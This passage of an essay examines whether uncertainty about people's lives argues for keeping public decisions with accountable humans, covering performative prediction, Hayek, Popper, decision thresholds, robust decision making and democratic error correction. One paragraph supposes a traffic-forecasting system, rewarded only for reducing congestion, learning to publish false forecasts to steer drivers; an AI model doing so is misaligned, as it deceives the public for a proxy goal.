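These results come from half of the sample, and Cantrell and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis on the other half. They also used only well-established methods. Newer ones might do better, particularly if they can use information that surveys leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models could predict British people's cognitive ability and education from essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. Everyone in that sample was born in 1958, so the result may not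 apply to children today, and the method would not have predicted the death of Bella's father. The upper limit on prediction is unknown, and the Challenge scores do not establish it.

Outcomes that are hard to predict for individuals can still be predictable for groups. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best model of how long individuals live had an R² of only 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. Pension funds can still plan for the average lifespan of a large group, because early and late deaths largely cancel out. Missing information about individuals is therefore a problem mainly for decisions about individual cases. A legislature that sets a pension age has less need to know who will die young, although it may care a great deal about those people.

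### Better prediction or wider help

If an agency cannot predict well who will need help, it can try to predict better or it can help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these choices. In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off share of a population and can examine only a limited number of people, so it starts with those whose predicted outcomes are worst. They measure success as the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches, and define

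prediction-access ratio = gain from examining more people / gain from predicting better

If the ratio is 2, extra capacity is the better investment as long as it costs less than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

They find that the ratio is above 1 in the conditions under which most such programmes work. If R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, and the agency can examine no more people than need help, a small increase in capacity does more good than an equal increase in R². Increasing R² does more good when predictions are almost worthless, because even a crude model is then a large improvement. It also does more good when predictions are almost perfect and capacity just matches need, because the remaining errors are then the only reason anyone misses out.

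Researchers used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to test how well a model could predict long-term unemployment, which German law defines as lasting more than a year. They trained the model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. Its R² was 0.15. About 15% of spells of unemployment were long-term, or about 1,500 for every 10,000 jobseekers. If the employment office interviewed the 1,000 people the model rated most at risk, it would reach about 420 of those 1,500, compared with 150 if it chose at random. With 2,500 interviews it would reach about 840. To reach three-quarters of the group, it would have to interview about 4,000 people.

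The office might also do nearly as well with a much simpler model. A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper reached between 1% and 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the complex model, and staff could explain its results. An office might prefer to spend the savings on more interviews.

The comparison depends on what each improvement costs. Raising R² by 0.01 may require a new database, while raising capacity by one percentage point may require a hundred new caseworkers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of training, but not for an investigation of suspected fraud or child abuse, where investigating more families would put more innocent ones under suspicion.

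Where the assumption holds, uncertainty about individuals gives the office a reason to be more generous. That uncertainty alone is not a reason to have an official choose whom to interview, since a caseworker cannot foresee a family's misfortunes either. But the size of the interview budget is a policy choice, and a better model cannot determine how much the public should spend to avoid missing people.

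### People who respond to rules

A prediction or policy can change the behaviour it is about, an effect known as reflexivity. When a decision changes what a person does, more data about their past is not enough to predict their behaviour.

Data on how people behaved under an old rule may not show how they would behave under a new one. This idea is called the Lucas critique, after the American economist Robert Lucas, who made it central to economic policy in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some thought that a government could accept more inflation to get more jobs. Lucas argued that the pattern depended on what people expected. Once workers and firms understood that the government meant to keep inflation high, they would allow for it in wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear.

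Lucas wanted economists to predict the effects of policy by modelling people's aims and constraints, which might stay the same when a rule changed, and working out the new behaviour from them. Many central banks now use such models, but economists still disagree about which features of behaviour are stable enough to rely on. A government can also try a new rule in a few places first to see how people react, although they may react differently once the rule applies everywhere and seems permanent.

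A related principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. In Colombia, for example, municipalities from the 1990s gave households a poverty score based on facts such as their housing and education, and those below a cut-off qualified for social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that an implausible number of households began to score just below the cut-off after municipal officials learned how the score worked. They attributed this to manipulation, and some of the evidence suggested that local politicians were doing it to win votes.

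A better model of poverty trained on old surveys would have had the same weakness, because the answers meant something different before money depended on them. A government could keep the formula secret to make manipulation harder, but people would then find it harder to challenge a wrong score. It could also use facts that are hard to fake. Reflexivity therefore makes some rules less reliable than others, but it does not make every rule useless.

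### When a forecast changes the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this problem for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. Developers often notice only that the data have changed, and respond by retraining the model on recent outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues ask when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

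Suppose a city publishes a forecast each morning of how many vehicles will cross a bridge per minute in the rush hour. If it predicted none, 90 would come. The higher the forecast, the more drivers stay away:

traffic = 90 − b × forecast

Here b measures how strongly drivers react. Suppose the city begins with a forecast of 40 and then each day publishes the previous day's traffic.

| Day | Forecast (b = 0.5) | Traffic (b = 0.5) | Forecast (b = 1.5) | Traffic (b = 1.5) |
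|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 55 | 62.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| 5 | 58.8 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 5.6 |

With b = 0.5, the forecast's distance from 60 halves every day, so it soon settles close to 60. With b = 1.5, its distance from 36 grows by half every day. By day 7 the forecast is so high that nobody comes, and from then on the bridge alternates between empty and full.

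Yet a correct forecast f exists in both cases. It satisfies f = 90 − b × f, so f = 90/(1 + b), which is 60 when b is 0.5 and 36 when b is 1.5. In the second case, if the city announces 36, then 36 vehicles per minute will come. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, because it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on it rather than against past outcomes. They also prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable prediction under certain conditions, which in this example require b to be less than 1.

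The swings when b is 1.5 are a fault of the method. If the city moved its forecast only halfway towards the previous day's traffic, it would publish 40, then 35, then 36.25, and would soon be very close to 36, without needing to know b. A slightly better automatic procedure can therefore handle reflexivity here, although the simple one fails.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the general point that a public prediction can come true even though people react to it, if the forecaster knows how they react and allows for this. They were answering the claim that any public prediction of human behaviour could defeat itself. They showed that a correct public forecast must exist if the outcome has upper and lower bounds and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. In the bridge example, suppose that traffic always lies between 0 and 90. Traffic cannot be below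 a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 90, so if it changes without jumps as the forecast rises from one to the other, at least one forecast must be correct. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

The proof fails if people's reactions jump. If every driver stays at home when the forecast is 50 or more, and comes when it is lower, then traffic will be either 0 or 90 and no forecast will be right. Large groups seldom behave like this, because people differ in how much traffic they will put up with. More often, the problem is that the forecaster does not know how people will react, or that their reactions change as they learn how the forecasts work. Grunberg and Modigliani prove that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it in time.

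There may also be more than one correct forecast. If a respected authority announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the authority announces that the bank is sound, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one, and whoever publishes a forecast is partly choosing what will happen.

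Accuracy can conflict with the city's aims. With b = 0.5, a false forecast of 80 would reduce traffic to 50, below the 60 that an honest forecast produces. If the developers rewarded a system only for reducing congestion, it could learn to publish false forecasts, at least until drivers noticed and stopped believing them. Someone must therefore decide whether the system should inform people or steer them.

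### Hayek and the replies from computation

Some thinkers have made much broader claims about what nobody can know about a society. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is dispersed among millions of people. A shipper knows which boats will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is about to break. Much of this knowledge is temporary, and some of it is skill that people could not write down. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less, even if they never hear about the mine.

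In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that scientists can predict only the general pattern of complex phenomena such as markets, not particular events. He compared them to a ball game between players of similar skill. He thought that someone who knew the state of every player's mind and body at each moment could probably predict the result, but that nobody could obtain those facts. Hayek was therefore mainly describing a shortage of data, though one he expected to be permanent. He came closer to describing a limit in principle in *The Sensory Order* (1952), where he argued that anything that explains a system in full detail must be more complex than the system itself. If he was right, no brain could fully explain itself, and no computer could fully model a society that included the computer, though it could still predict one household or one market.

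Several economists have replied that computers can overcome Hayek's problem. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a computer could solve a planned economy's equations in less than a second. Lange answered an older worry about the amount of arithmetic, but not Hayek's question of how planners would get the figures for the equations. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued that workplaces could report their stocks and needs over a network, and that the calculations were feasible because making each product requires only a few of the others. More recently, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have argued that AI could turn much local knowledge into data and make central decisions more efficient than they used to be.

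These replies have become stronger as shops, vehicles and phones have begun to record things that only people on the spot used to know. They are less convincing about knowledge that does not exist until somebody has to choose. For example, a firm may not know how it would replace tin until tin becomes expensive. People may also report falsely if the plan depends on what they say. A manager who expects the centre to cut every request has good reason to ask for too much, so the plan changes the data it is based on. More computing power does not make people report honestly, although cross-checks and better incentives may help.

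Hayek's argument is hard to use in defence of keeping decisions with ministers, because he objected to any central authority that tries to direct an economy in detail. His argument applies to a human planning board at least as much as to an AI system. It supports leaving some decisions to markets or local people, which is different from having an official in the capital approve a computer's output.

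Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, applies Hayek's argument to AI in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* and later papers. He thinks algorithms often make more accurate judgements than people when there are many similar past cases. He expects them to be poor at predicting revolutions, romantic attraction and the success of new songs or books, mainly because they lack the necessary data. Such outcomes may depend on chance meetings, someone's mood, or opinions that people hide until it is safe to express them. Sunstein leaves open the extent to which better data will help, but he doubts that any calculation made in advance can overcome all these difficulties.

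An experiment that Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006 shows how social influence can have this effect. More than 14,000 people listened to unfamiliar songs on a website and could download those they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to eight groups, whose members could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Every group had the same songs, but different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, as judged by listeners who couldn't see download counts, seldom did very badly, and the worst seldom did very well, but almost any other result was possible. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs could have predicted only roughly which would succeed. One who could watch the early downloads would have done better, so here too the uncertainty depended on when the forecast was made.

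### Popper, Landgrebe and Smith on limits in principle

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no amount of data could make the future course of history predictable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He thought this applied to calculating machines as well as to scientists, since no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

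The argument holds for the content of a discovery, but people can often predict something less specific. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964, and decades later they could predict that a new collider would probably either find it or rule it out, though not which. Analysts can extend a steady fall in the price of solar panels without knowing what inventions will continue it. A faster computer can predict what a slower one will calculate, though the faster one's own later results remain unknown. Popper himself accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

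His limit therefore matters most for policies with effects over many decades, such as a plan for the energy system or for schools, and hardly matters when an office must decide this month whether a family qualifies for housing support. It is not a reason to prefer ministers to machines, because a minister cannot foresee a discovery either. It is a reason for both to avoid commitments that a later generation could not undo.

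In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human minds and societies are complex systems whose parts and relations keep changing, and whose behaviour depends on their history and surroundings. A computer can run only a mathematical model, which needs either equations that stay valid or past data that represent the future. Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems provide neither, so no model can predict their behaviour exactly, however much data is collected.

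This may be true of exact models, but much useful prediction relies on inexact ones. The atmosphere is also a complex system in many of these respects, and forecasters still predict it well for a week. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can work for limited purposes, so their argument cannot show in advance which purposes are out of reach. They also argued that machines would not master human language. Language models have since learned to hold long, fluent conversations, though Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fluency is not mastery. Similarly, an old estimate held that forecasting the weather from past data would need 10³⁰ years of records. In both cases, people overcame a practical limit without the perfect model or data that had seemed necessary. A ministry deciding how many training places to fund can use an inexact model of the labour market if its forecasts are good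 enough for that decision, which only tests on real outcomes can show.

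## How a forecast becomes a decision: value judgements under uncertainty

Whether a forecast is good enough for a decision depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be. The second premise of the argument from uncertainty is that evidence alone cannot determine how bad each mistake would be, so someone must choose which errors to risk. The simplest test of this premise is a decision in which everybody accepts the forecast.

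### The threshold for acting

Meteorologists have a standard way to turn a probability into a decision. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it with several examples, including a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Let C be the cost of evacuating, L the loss that evacuating would avoid if the hurricane struck, and p the probability that it strikes. Without an evacuation, the expected loss is p × L. Evacuating is worthwhile if this is greater than C, so the governor should

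evacuate if p > C / L

Suppose that evacuating costs $20 million and would avoid a loss of $400 million. The threshold for evacuating is then 20/400, or 5%. If the avoidable loss is only $200 million, the threshold is 10%. A forecast of 8% therefore leads to opposite decisions under the two valuations. Under the first, the expected loss from staying is $32 million, so the governor should spend $20 million to prevent it. Under the second, the expected loss is $16 million, less than the cost of evacuating, so the governor should leave people where they are.

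An evacuation mainly saves people, because buildings can't be moved. Two officials who both expect it to save 40 lives may still value it differently, if one values each life at $10 million and the other at $5 million. Palmer and Richardson note that the loss can include human suffering, but that the method requires a number for it. Economists can estimate such a number from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. A government still has to decide whether to use that estimate, and whether to count a child's life and a 90-year-old's equally.

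The officials' disagreement affects the decision only if the forecast lies between their two thresholds. At 2% both would wait, and at 30% both would evacuate. If forecasts were perfect, every probability would be 0% or 100% and the officials would always agree. Better forecasts can therefore reduce the number of decisions that depend on values, but irreducible uncertainty limits that reduction.

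Even the choice of a forecasting system can involve a judgement about errors. For each ratio of cost to loss, Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than knowing how often the event usually happens. For rain in Europe in the summer of 2014, a single detailed forecast had no value to users with very low or very high ratios, while an ensemble was useful to many more of them. Averaging this value over all ratios gives a standard measure of skill based on the Brier score. An official who chooses the system with the best Brier score therefore gives equal importance to thresholds of 5%, 50% and 95%, although only the low ones matter much for evacuations.

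### Rudner and Douglas on the cost of being wrong

Similar judgements arise before a forecast reaches an official. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. He argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

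One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This reply is not very convincing, because a forecaster can be 8% confident of a disaster without accepting a claim about the correct level of confidence. But the objection does not refute the second premise, because if the forecaster reports only the 8%, the governor still has to choose a threshold.

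In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) makes the stronger argument that scientists have to choose between errors long before they have a result to report. She examined research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and in particular a 1978 rat study by Dow Chemical toxicologists that regulators relied on heavily. The researchers first needed a statistical standard for deciding whether dioxin had caused extra cancers. A stricter standard misses more real harm but produces fewer false alarms. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

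Pathologists then had to decide which growths in the rats' livers were cancerous. If they treated borderline growths as harmless, dioxin would look safer and governments might regulate it too little. If they treated them as cancers, industry might pay for unnecessary rules.

Finally, scientists had to interpret the results at low doses. The lowest dose produced no clear increase in cancer, but with only 50 rats at each dose, the study was too small to detect an increase of one percentage point. An increase of that size would matter greatly in a population of millions. Some scientists assumed there was a safe dose, while others assumed the risk shrank with the dose but never reached zero. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those in countries that did not, such as the United States.

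Douglas holds that the consequences of an error can affect how much evidence scientists should demand for a claim, but that wanting the claim to be true is never evidence for it. In the same way, a governor who is especially afraid of drownings has a reason to lower the threshold for evacuation, but not to announce a forecast of 8% as 20%.

The Prindle Institute (2021), an American ethics institute, explains the philosopher Koray Karaca's argument that the developers of an AI system face the same choice when they train it. A learning algorithm adjusts itself to reduce its total error, and its developers decide how much each kind of error counts. Giving every error the same weight is also a value judgement. A system that treated a missed hurricane and an unnecessary evacuation as equally bad would evacuate only when the chance of disaster was above 50%. In the example with a 5% threshold,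 an unnecessary evacuation wastes $20 million, while failing to evacuate before a disaster costs $380 million more than evacuating would have. The developers would therefore have to give a missed hurricane 19 times as much weight as an unnecessary evacuation.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks that some arguments for the influence of values on machine learning are too quick, because developers have good reasons for some design choices that concern only the quality of the predictions. He still agrees that values other than predictive quality inevitably enter when developers put those reasons into practice.

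Even a judgement about how predictable people are can hurt them if it is wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Rudner's and Douglas's argument to the Fragile Families Challenge. If researchers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may give up policies that would have worked. If researchers wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. Someone who uses the first premise to argue against automation also takes one of these risks.

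### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Everyone in the evacuation example accepted the forecast of 8%. A city planning sea defences for the end of the century may face deep uncertainty, because its experts cannot agree how likely a large rise in sea level is. Suppose the city must choose between three designs. The first three columns of figures in the table show each design's total cost in millions, including flood damage, if the sea rises a little, a moderate amount or a lot.

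| Design | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Average cost | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 130 | 53.3 | 55 | 130 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 80 | 56.7 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 65 | 75 |

If the city gives the three futures equal weight, it compares average costs, which are (10 + 20 + 130)/3 = 53.3 for A, (40 + 50 + 80)/3 = 56.7 for B, and 75 for C. The city then builds A because it has the lowest average cost.

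It could instead try to limit its regret, which is the extra cost of a design compared with the best design for the future that actually occurs. The lowest costs across the three futures are 10, 20 and 75. A's regrets are 0, 0 and 55, B's are 30, 30 and 5, and C's are 65, 55 and 0. B has the smallest maximum regret, so the city builds B.

A city that wants the best worst case compares only the highest cost of each design, which is 130 for A, 80 for B and 75 for C, so it builds C. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, traces this rule to the mathematician Abraham Wald and the regret rule to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage.

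Sinn himself defended equal weights, arguing that anyone who knows the possible futures but nothing about their likelihood, and who accepts two axioms of standard decision theory, must treat the futures as equally probable. But the choice then depends on how people divide up the futures, as *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) points out. If the city's engineers split "high rise" into "high" and "very high", with the same costs in both, the average cost of A becomes (10 + 20 + 130 + 130)/4 = 72.5, and the average cost of B becomes 62.5. The city would now build B, even though it has no new information about the sea.

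The worst-case rule has a different weakness. It chooses design C, which costs 35 million more than B if the rise is low and 25 million more if it is medium, to save only 5 million if the rise is high. Lecture notes from the University of Milan (2024) state that no rule for decisions without probabilities can have every property that people would want. The city therefore has to decide which weakness it can accept.

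The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, like Savage, holds that people can always assign probabilities, and he thinks all the rules for deciding without them are terrible. If the city assigns probabilities and minimizes expected cost, its problem becomes easier. Choosing B instead of A costs 30 million more if the rise is low or medium, but saves 50 million if it is high. B is therefore cheaper than A on average if the chance of a high rise is more than 30/80, or 37.5%. C can be the cheapest only if that chance is above 83%. The experts only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below 37.5%, not on an exact probability.

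If one expert puts the chance of a flood at 30% and another at 50%, the city must choose whom to rely on. Relying on the first risks a flood that B would have made less costly, and relying on the second risks spending 30 million unnecessarily. The city may also reasonably care about more than the average cost, particularly if a loss of 130 million would bankrupt it.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems of this kind. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

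The people involved in a decision first list their goals, their options and the things they are uncertain about. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without having to agree on how likely each future is. A statistical program searches the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. The search might show, for example, that design A's costs become unacceptable if the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres and severe storms also become more frequent. The city can then discuss whether to accept that risk, and the engineers can look for a better plan.

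A plan that can be changed later is often better. The engineers might build A on wider foundations, so that the city could raise the wall if tide gauges showed the sea rising quickly. If this new design, D, cost 20, 30 and 85 million in the three futures, its average cost would be 45 million and its largest regret 10 million, both lower than for any of the three original designs. People who disagreed about A and B could then agree on D. Those who care only about the worst case would still prefer C, which would cost 75 million if the sea rose the most, compared with 85 million for D.

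*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how seven American states worked together on a larger problem of this kind, using the method to find ways of making the Colorado River basin less vulnerable to water shortages. A computer can do most of the calculation in such a study, but people still decide which goals matter, what counts as failure and which futures to test. Ranking plans by the share of futures in which they succeed also involves a judgement, because it gives every tested future equal weight. A plan like A would look worse if analysts added more futures with a high sea level.

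The method's developers intend the computer to support discussion, not to rank the options by itself. An automated system could run the same tests and report only that the city should build D. *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* (2025) warns that political leaders may treat AI advice as more certain than it is, or assume there is no alternative to it. A minister who saw only the recommendation would not know that C was better in the worst case, so could not ask whether the worst case mattered more.

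### Fixing the values once

A defender of automation can accept all of this and reply that nobody has to make new value judgements for each case. A legislature could decide in advance how much to spend to save a life and how cautious to be when experts disagree, and an automated system could apply those decisions. Governments sometimes fix rules in advance for other reasons, such as speed or the need to make a credible commitment, but this argument does not depend on them.

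*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) builds the idea into a procedure for certifying AI systems. Before regulators can test a system, a public process must decide what rate of failure society will accept. Neither the training data nor the developer can supply this number. The number and the reasons for it go into a record that regulators can audit and affected people can challenge. The number can change if the system's circumstances change. This could be more open than leaving the decision to an official who has never written down how much risk is too much. It would also prevent two governors with the same forecast from treating similar towns differently.

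The reply is strong when the cases are alike and the legislature has thought about what can go wrong, but weaker in situations the legislature did not foresee. Suppose a law sets the value of a life and the cost of evacuating each resident, and a hurricane approaches during an epidemic. Infections in crowded shelters could kill people, but the law doesn't account for infections, so the system still compares 8% with 5%.

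Some of the missing information may not be factual. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) uses a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that distinguishes uncertainty about facts, about what is possible, and about one's own values. More facts may not resolve the last two. For example, legislators may never have considered how to weigh deaths from infection against deaths from drowning, and so have no settled view for a system to apply.

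Developers could program the system to pass unusual cases to an official, but the system would first have to detect them. The weather models that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong storms gave no sign that their forecasts of such storms were wrong.

Goals can also conflict in cases that everybody foresaw. A housing law may require an agency to help those in greatest need and also to ensure that no group goes without. Legislators can sometimes pass a law because it leaves such a conflict unresolved. But a computer program needs exact instructions, so the people who write it have to settle the conflict if parliament has not.

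Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two rules that public agencies often use when they cannot help everyone. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the most urgent category before it moves to the next. Under weighted shares, each category receives a fixed share of what is available. Moon and Guha assume that the agency treats everyone within a category equally, so any difference between groups comes from the rule itself.

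In a hypothetical example, 300 applicants seek housing, with 100 each in urgent, serious and moderate need. Half are single adults and half are families. The urgent category contains 90 single adults and 10 families, the serious category 50 of each, and the moderate category 10 single adults and 90 families. Under weighted shares, the three categories receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the homes. The table shows the share of each group that gets a home.

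| Homes available | Strict ranking: single adults | Strict ranking: families | Weighted shares: single adults | Weighted shares: families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 93% | 40% | 83% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 7% | 41% | 25% |
| 50 | 30% | 3% | 21% | 13% |

With 200 homes, strict ranking gives single adults about 2.3 times the families' chance of a home. With 100 homes, the same rule gives them nine times the chance. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. In this example it stops at nine because the urgent category includes 10 families. Weighted shares keep the ratio at about 1.6, but with 100 homes they leave 50 people in urgent need without a home while housing 20 in moderate need.

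Whether a system seems fairer also depends on the measure used. When the number of homes falls from 100 to 50 under strict ranking, the gap between the groups halves, from 53 to 27 percentage points, but the ratio does not change. A single adult and a family could look at the same figures and disagree about whether the system had become fairer.

A legislature that approved strict ranking when there were 200 homes may therefore not have approved the rule's effects after a budget cut. It could limit the ratio in advance, or require a new vote whenever the budget falls below a certain level. Either measure would be a good reason to review the rule regularly, but an official would not need to decide each application, since an official who followed the same ranking would reach the same result.

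Officials also work with incomplete instructions. In 1990, seven pathologists re-examined the liver slides from the dioxin study. Specialists had recently revised the categories to make such judgements clearer, but Douglas reports that the seven still could not readily agree and settled the matter by majority vote. Caseworkers similarly use their own judgement to fill gaps in a housing law, and two of them may fill the same gap differently. An automated system could at least fill it the same way every time.

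Consistency is an advantage if the system fills the gap well, but a system that fills it badly repeats the mistake in every similar case. The pathologists' disagreement also showed that the slides were hard to classify, whereas a single system may give one answer without any sign of doubt. Its designers could avoid this by making it report how close each case was, or by comparing several systems. Somebody needs to notice the gaps and have the authority to fill them, whoever applies the rule. For a delayed passport, correcting the rule at its next review may be enough. If a gap could cause a family to lose its home, someone has to find it before the decision takes effect.

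## Whether democratic debate handles uncertainty better

The third premise of the argument from uncertainty is that the choice of which errors to risk belongs to accountable people and public debate, which can also correct mistakes. A family harmed by a gap in a housing rule can complain, but the rule will change only if someone with power has a reason to listen. Defenders of the premise often fail to distinguish four arguments: that democracies learn from failure, that many perspectives find better answers than a few, that people have a right to a say in the laws that bind them, and that citizens must be able to challenge those who decide.

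A government that could foresee every effect of every policy would have no failures to learn from and no need of other people's knowledge. The arguments for democratic debate from error correction and diversity therefore depend on uncertainty. The argument from legitimacy would still hold without it, because citizens could still claim a say in what the government should aim for. The argument from accountability depends partly on uncertainty, since citizens would have fewer mistakes to challenge but could still demand reasons.

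### Learning from failure

Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, also drew a political conclusion from human fallibility. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he proposed that philosophers stop asking who should rule, and ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He wanted governments that people can dismiss without bloodshed, and reforms small enough for everyone to see what went wrong. The American philosopher John Dewey had written in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches, and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. In 2006 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson built on Dewey's work to describe democracy as a series of experiments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

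1. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a policy.
2. The people who live with the effects often notice failures that officials have no record of.
3. Officials are more likely to act on such reports if citizens can speak freely, organise and vote them out.
4. Governments under this pressure will therefore find and correct more of their mistakes.

Anderson's example comes from the economist Bina Agarwal, who studied village groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. In many of them, men made the rules, although women gathered most of the firewood. The groups therefore lacked information about how much wood households needed, and they closed the forest to people gathering it. Many women broke the rules.

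The main objection is that voters are poor judges of what has failed. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. This is strong evidence against relying on elections alone, but it matters less for complaints, lawsuits and newspaper investigations, which can expose a specific failure without the whole electorate having to understand it. None of these methods helps much if the mistake is permanent, such as building a sea wall in the wrong place.

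An automated system could do some of this work faster than any parliament because it can check results every day. But it can only check what someone records. Suppose the housing office refuses loans to the 500 households with a 30% risk of arrears. The local economy then improves, and their risk falls to 10%. The office cannot see this in its repayment records, which cover only families that received loans. The system could find out by lending to 50 of the refused households at random, of whom about 45 would repay. It could also read thousands of complaints in any language. A well-designed system can therefore do much of the second step, and do parts of it better than an overworked office.

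The third step is harder to automate. A system built to reduce arrears would keep doing so even if every complaint came from a homeless family. Someone outside the system must be able to decide that the target is wrong and have the power to change it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that this outside pressure is valuable but can work slowly. Sorota recalls in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that automated systems helped the government falsely accuse more than 20,000 families of fraud. Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed what had happened. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in 2017, but the government did not resign until 2021. Officials and legislators had also made the harsh rules, so the case is not a contest between human judgement and a machine.

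The argument from error correction therefore supports democratic control over an automated system's goals and an easy way to shut the system down, but it does not require an official to approve every loan.

### When many perspectives help

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result now called the jury theorem. It applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and everyone votes for the one they believe is correct. Voters' errors must be independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each voter is also more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

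Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of three voters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Suppose that voters judge independently, except that they all read the same newspaper, which misleads them on one question in five. Each voter is right 30% of the time on those questions and 67.5% of the time on the rest. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but in a large electorate the majority is almost always wrong on the questions where the newspaper misleads them.

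| Number of voters | Majority is right: independent errors | Majority is right: shared newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

A larger group cannot be right more than 80% of the time, because it is almost always wrong on the questions where the newspaper misleads it. The theorem also works in reverse. If voters are right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2007 that American voters are in this position on some economic questions, because they share mistakes such as underestimating the benefits of foreign trade.

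Another argument for diversity is that it helps groups find solutions. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated teams that looked for the largest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each member had three jump lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11 places, and moved whenever a jump led to a larger number. The members took turns until none of them could find a larger number. Ten members chosen at random did better on average than the ten who performed best alone, because the best performers tended to use similar jumps and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team beats a team of the best performers.

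The political theorist Hélène Landemore applied this result to politics in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Nobody knows which problems a country will face over the next decade, so nobody can choose the right experts in advance. She argues that including everyone, or a random sample of citizens, is the safest way to have the relevant perspective available when a problem comes up.

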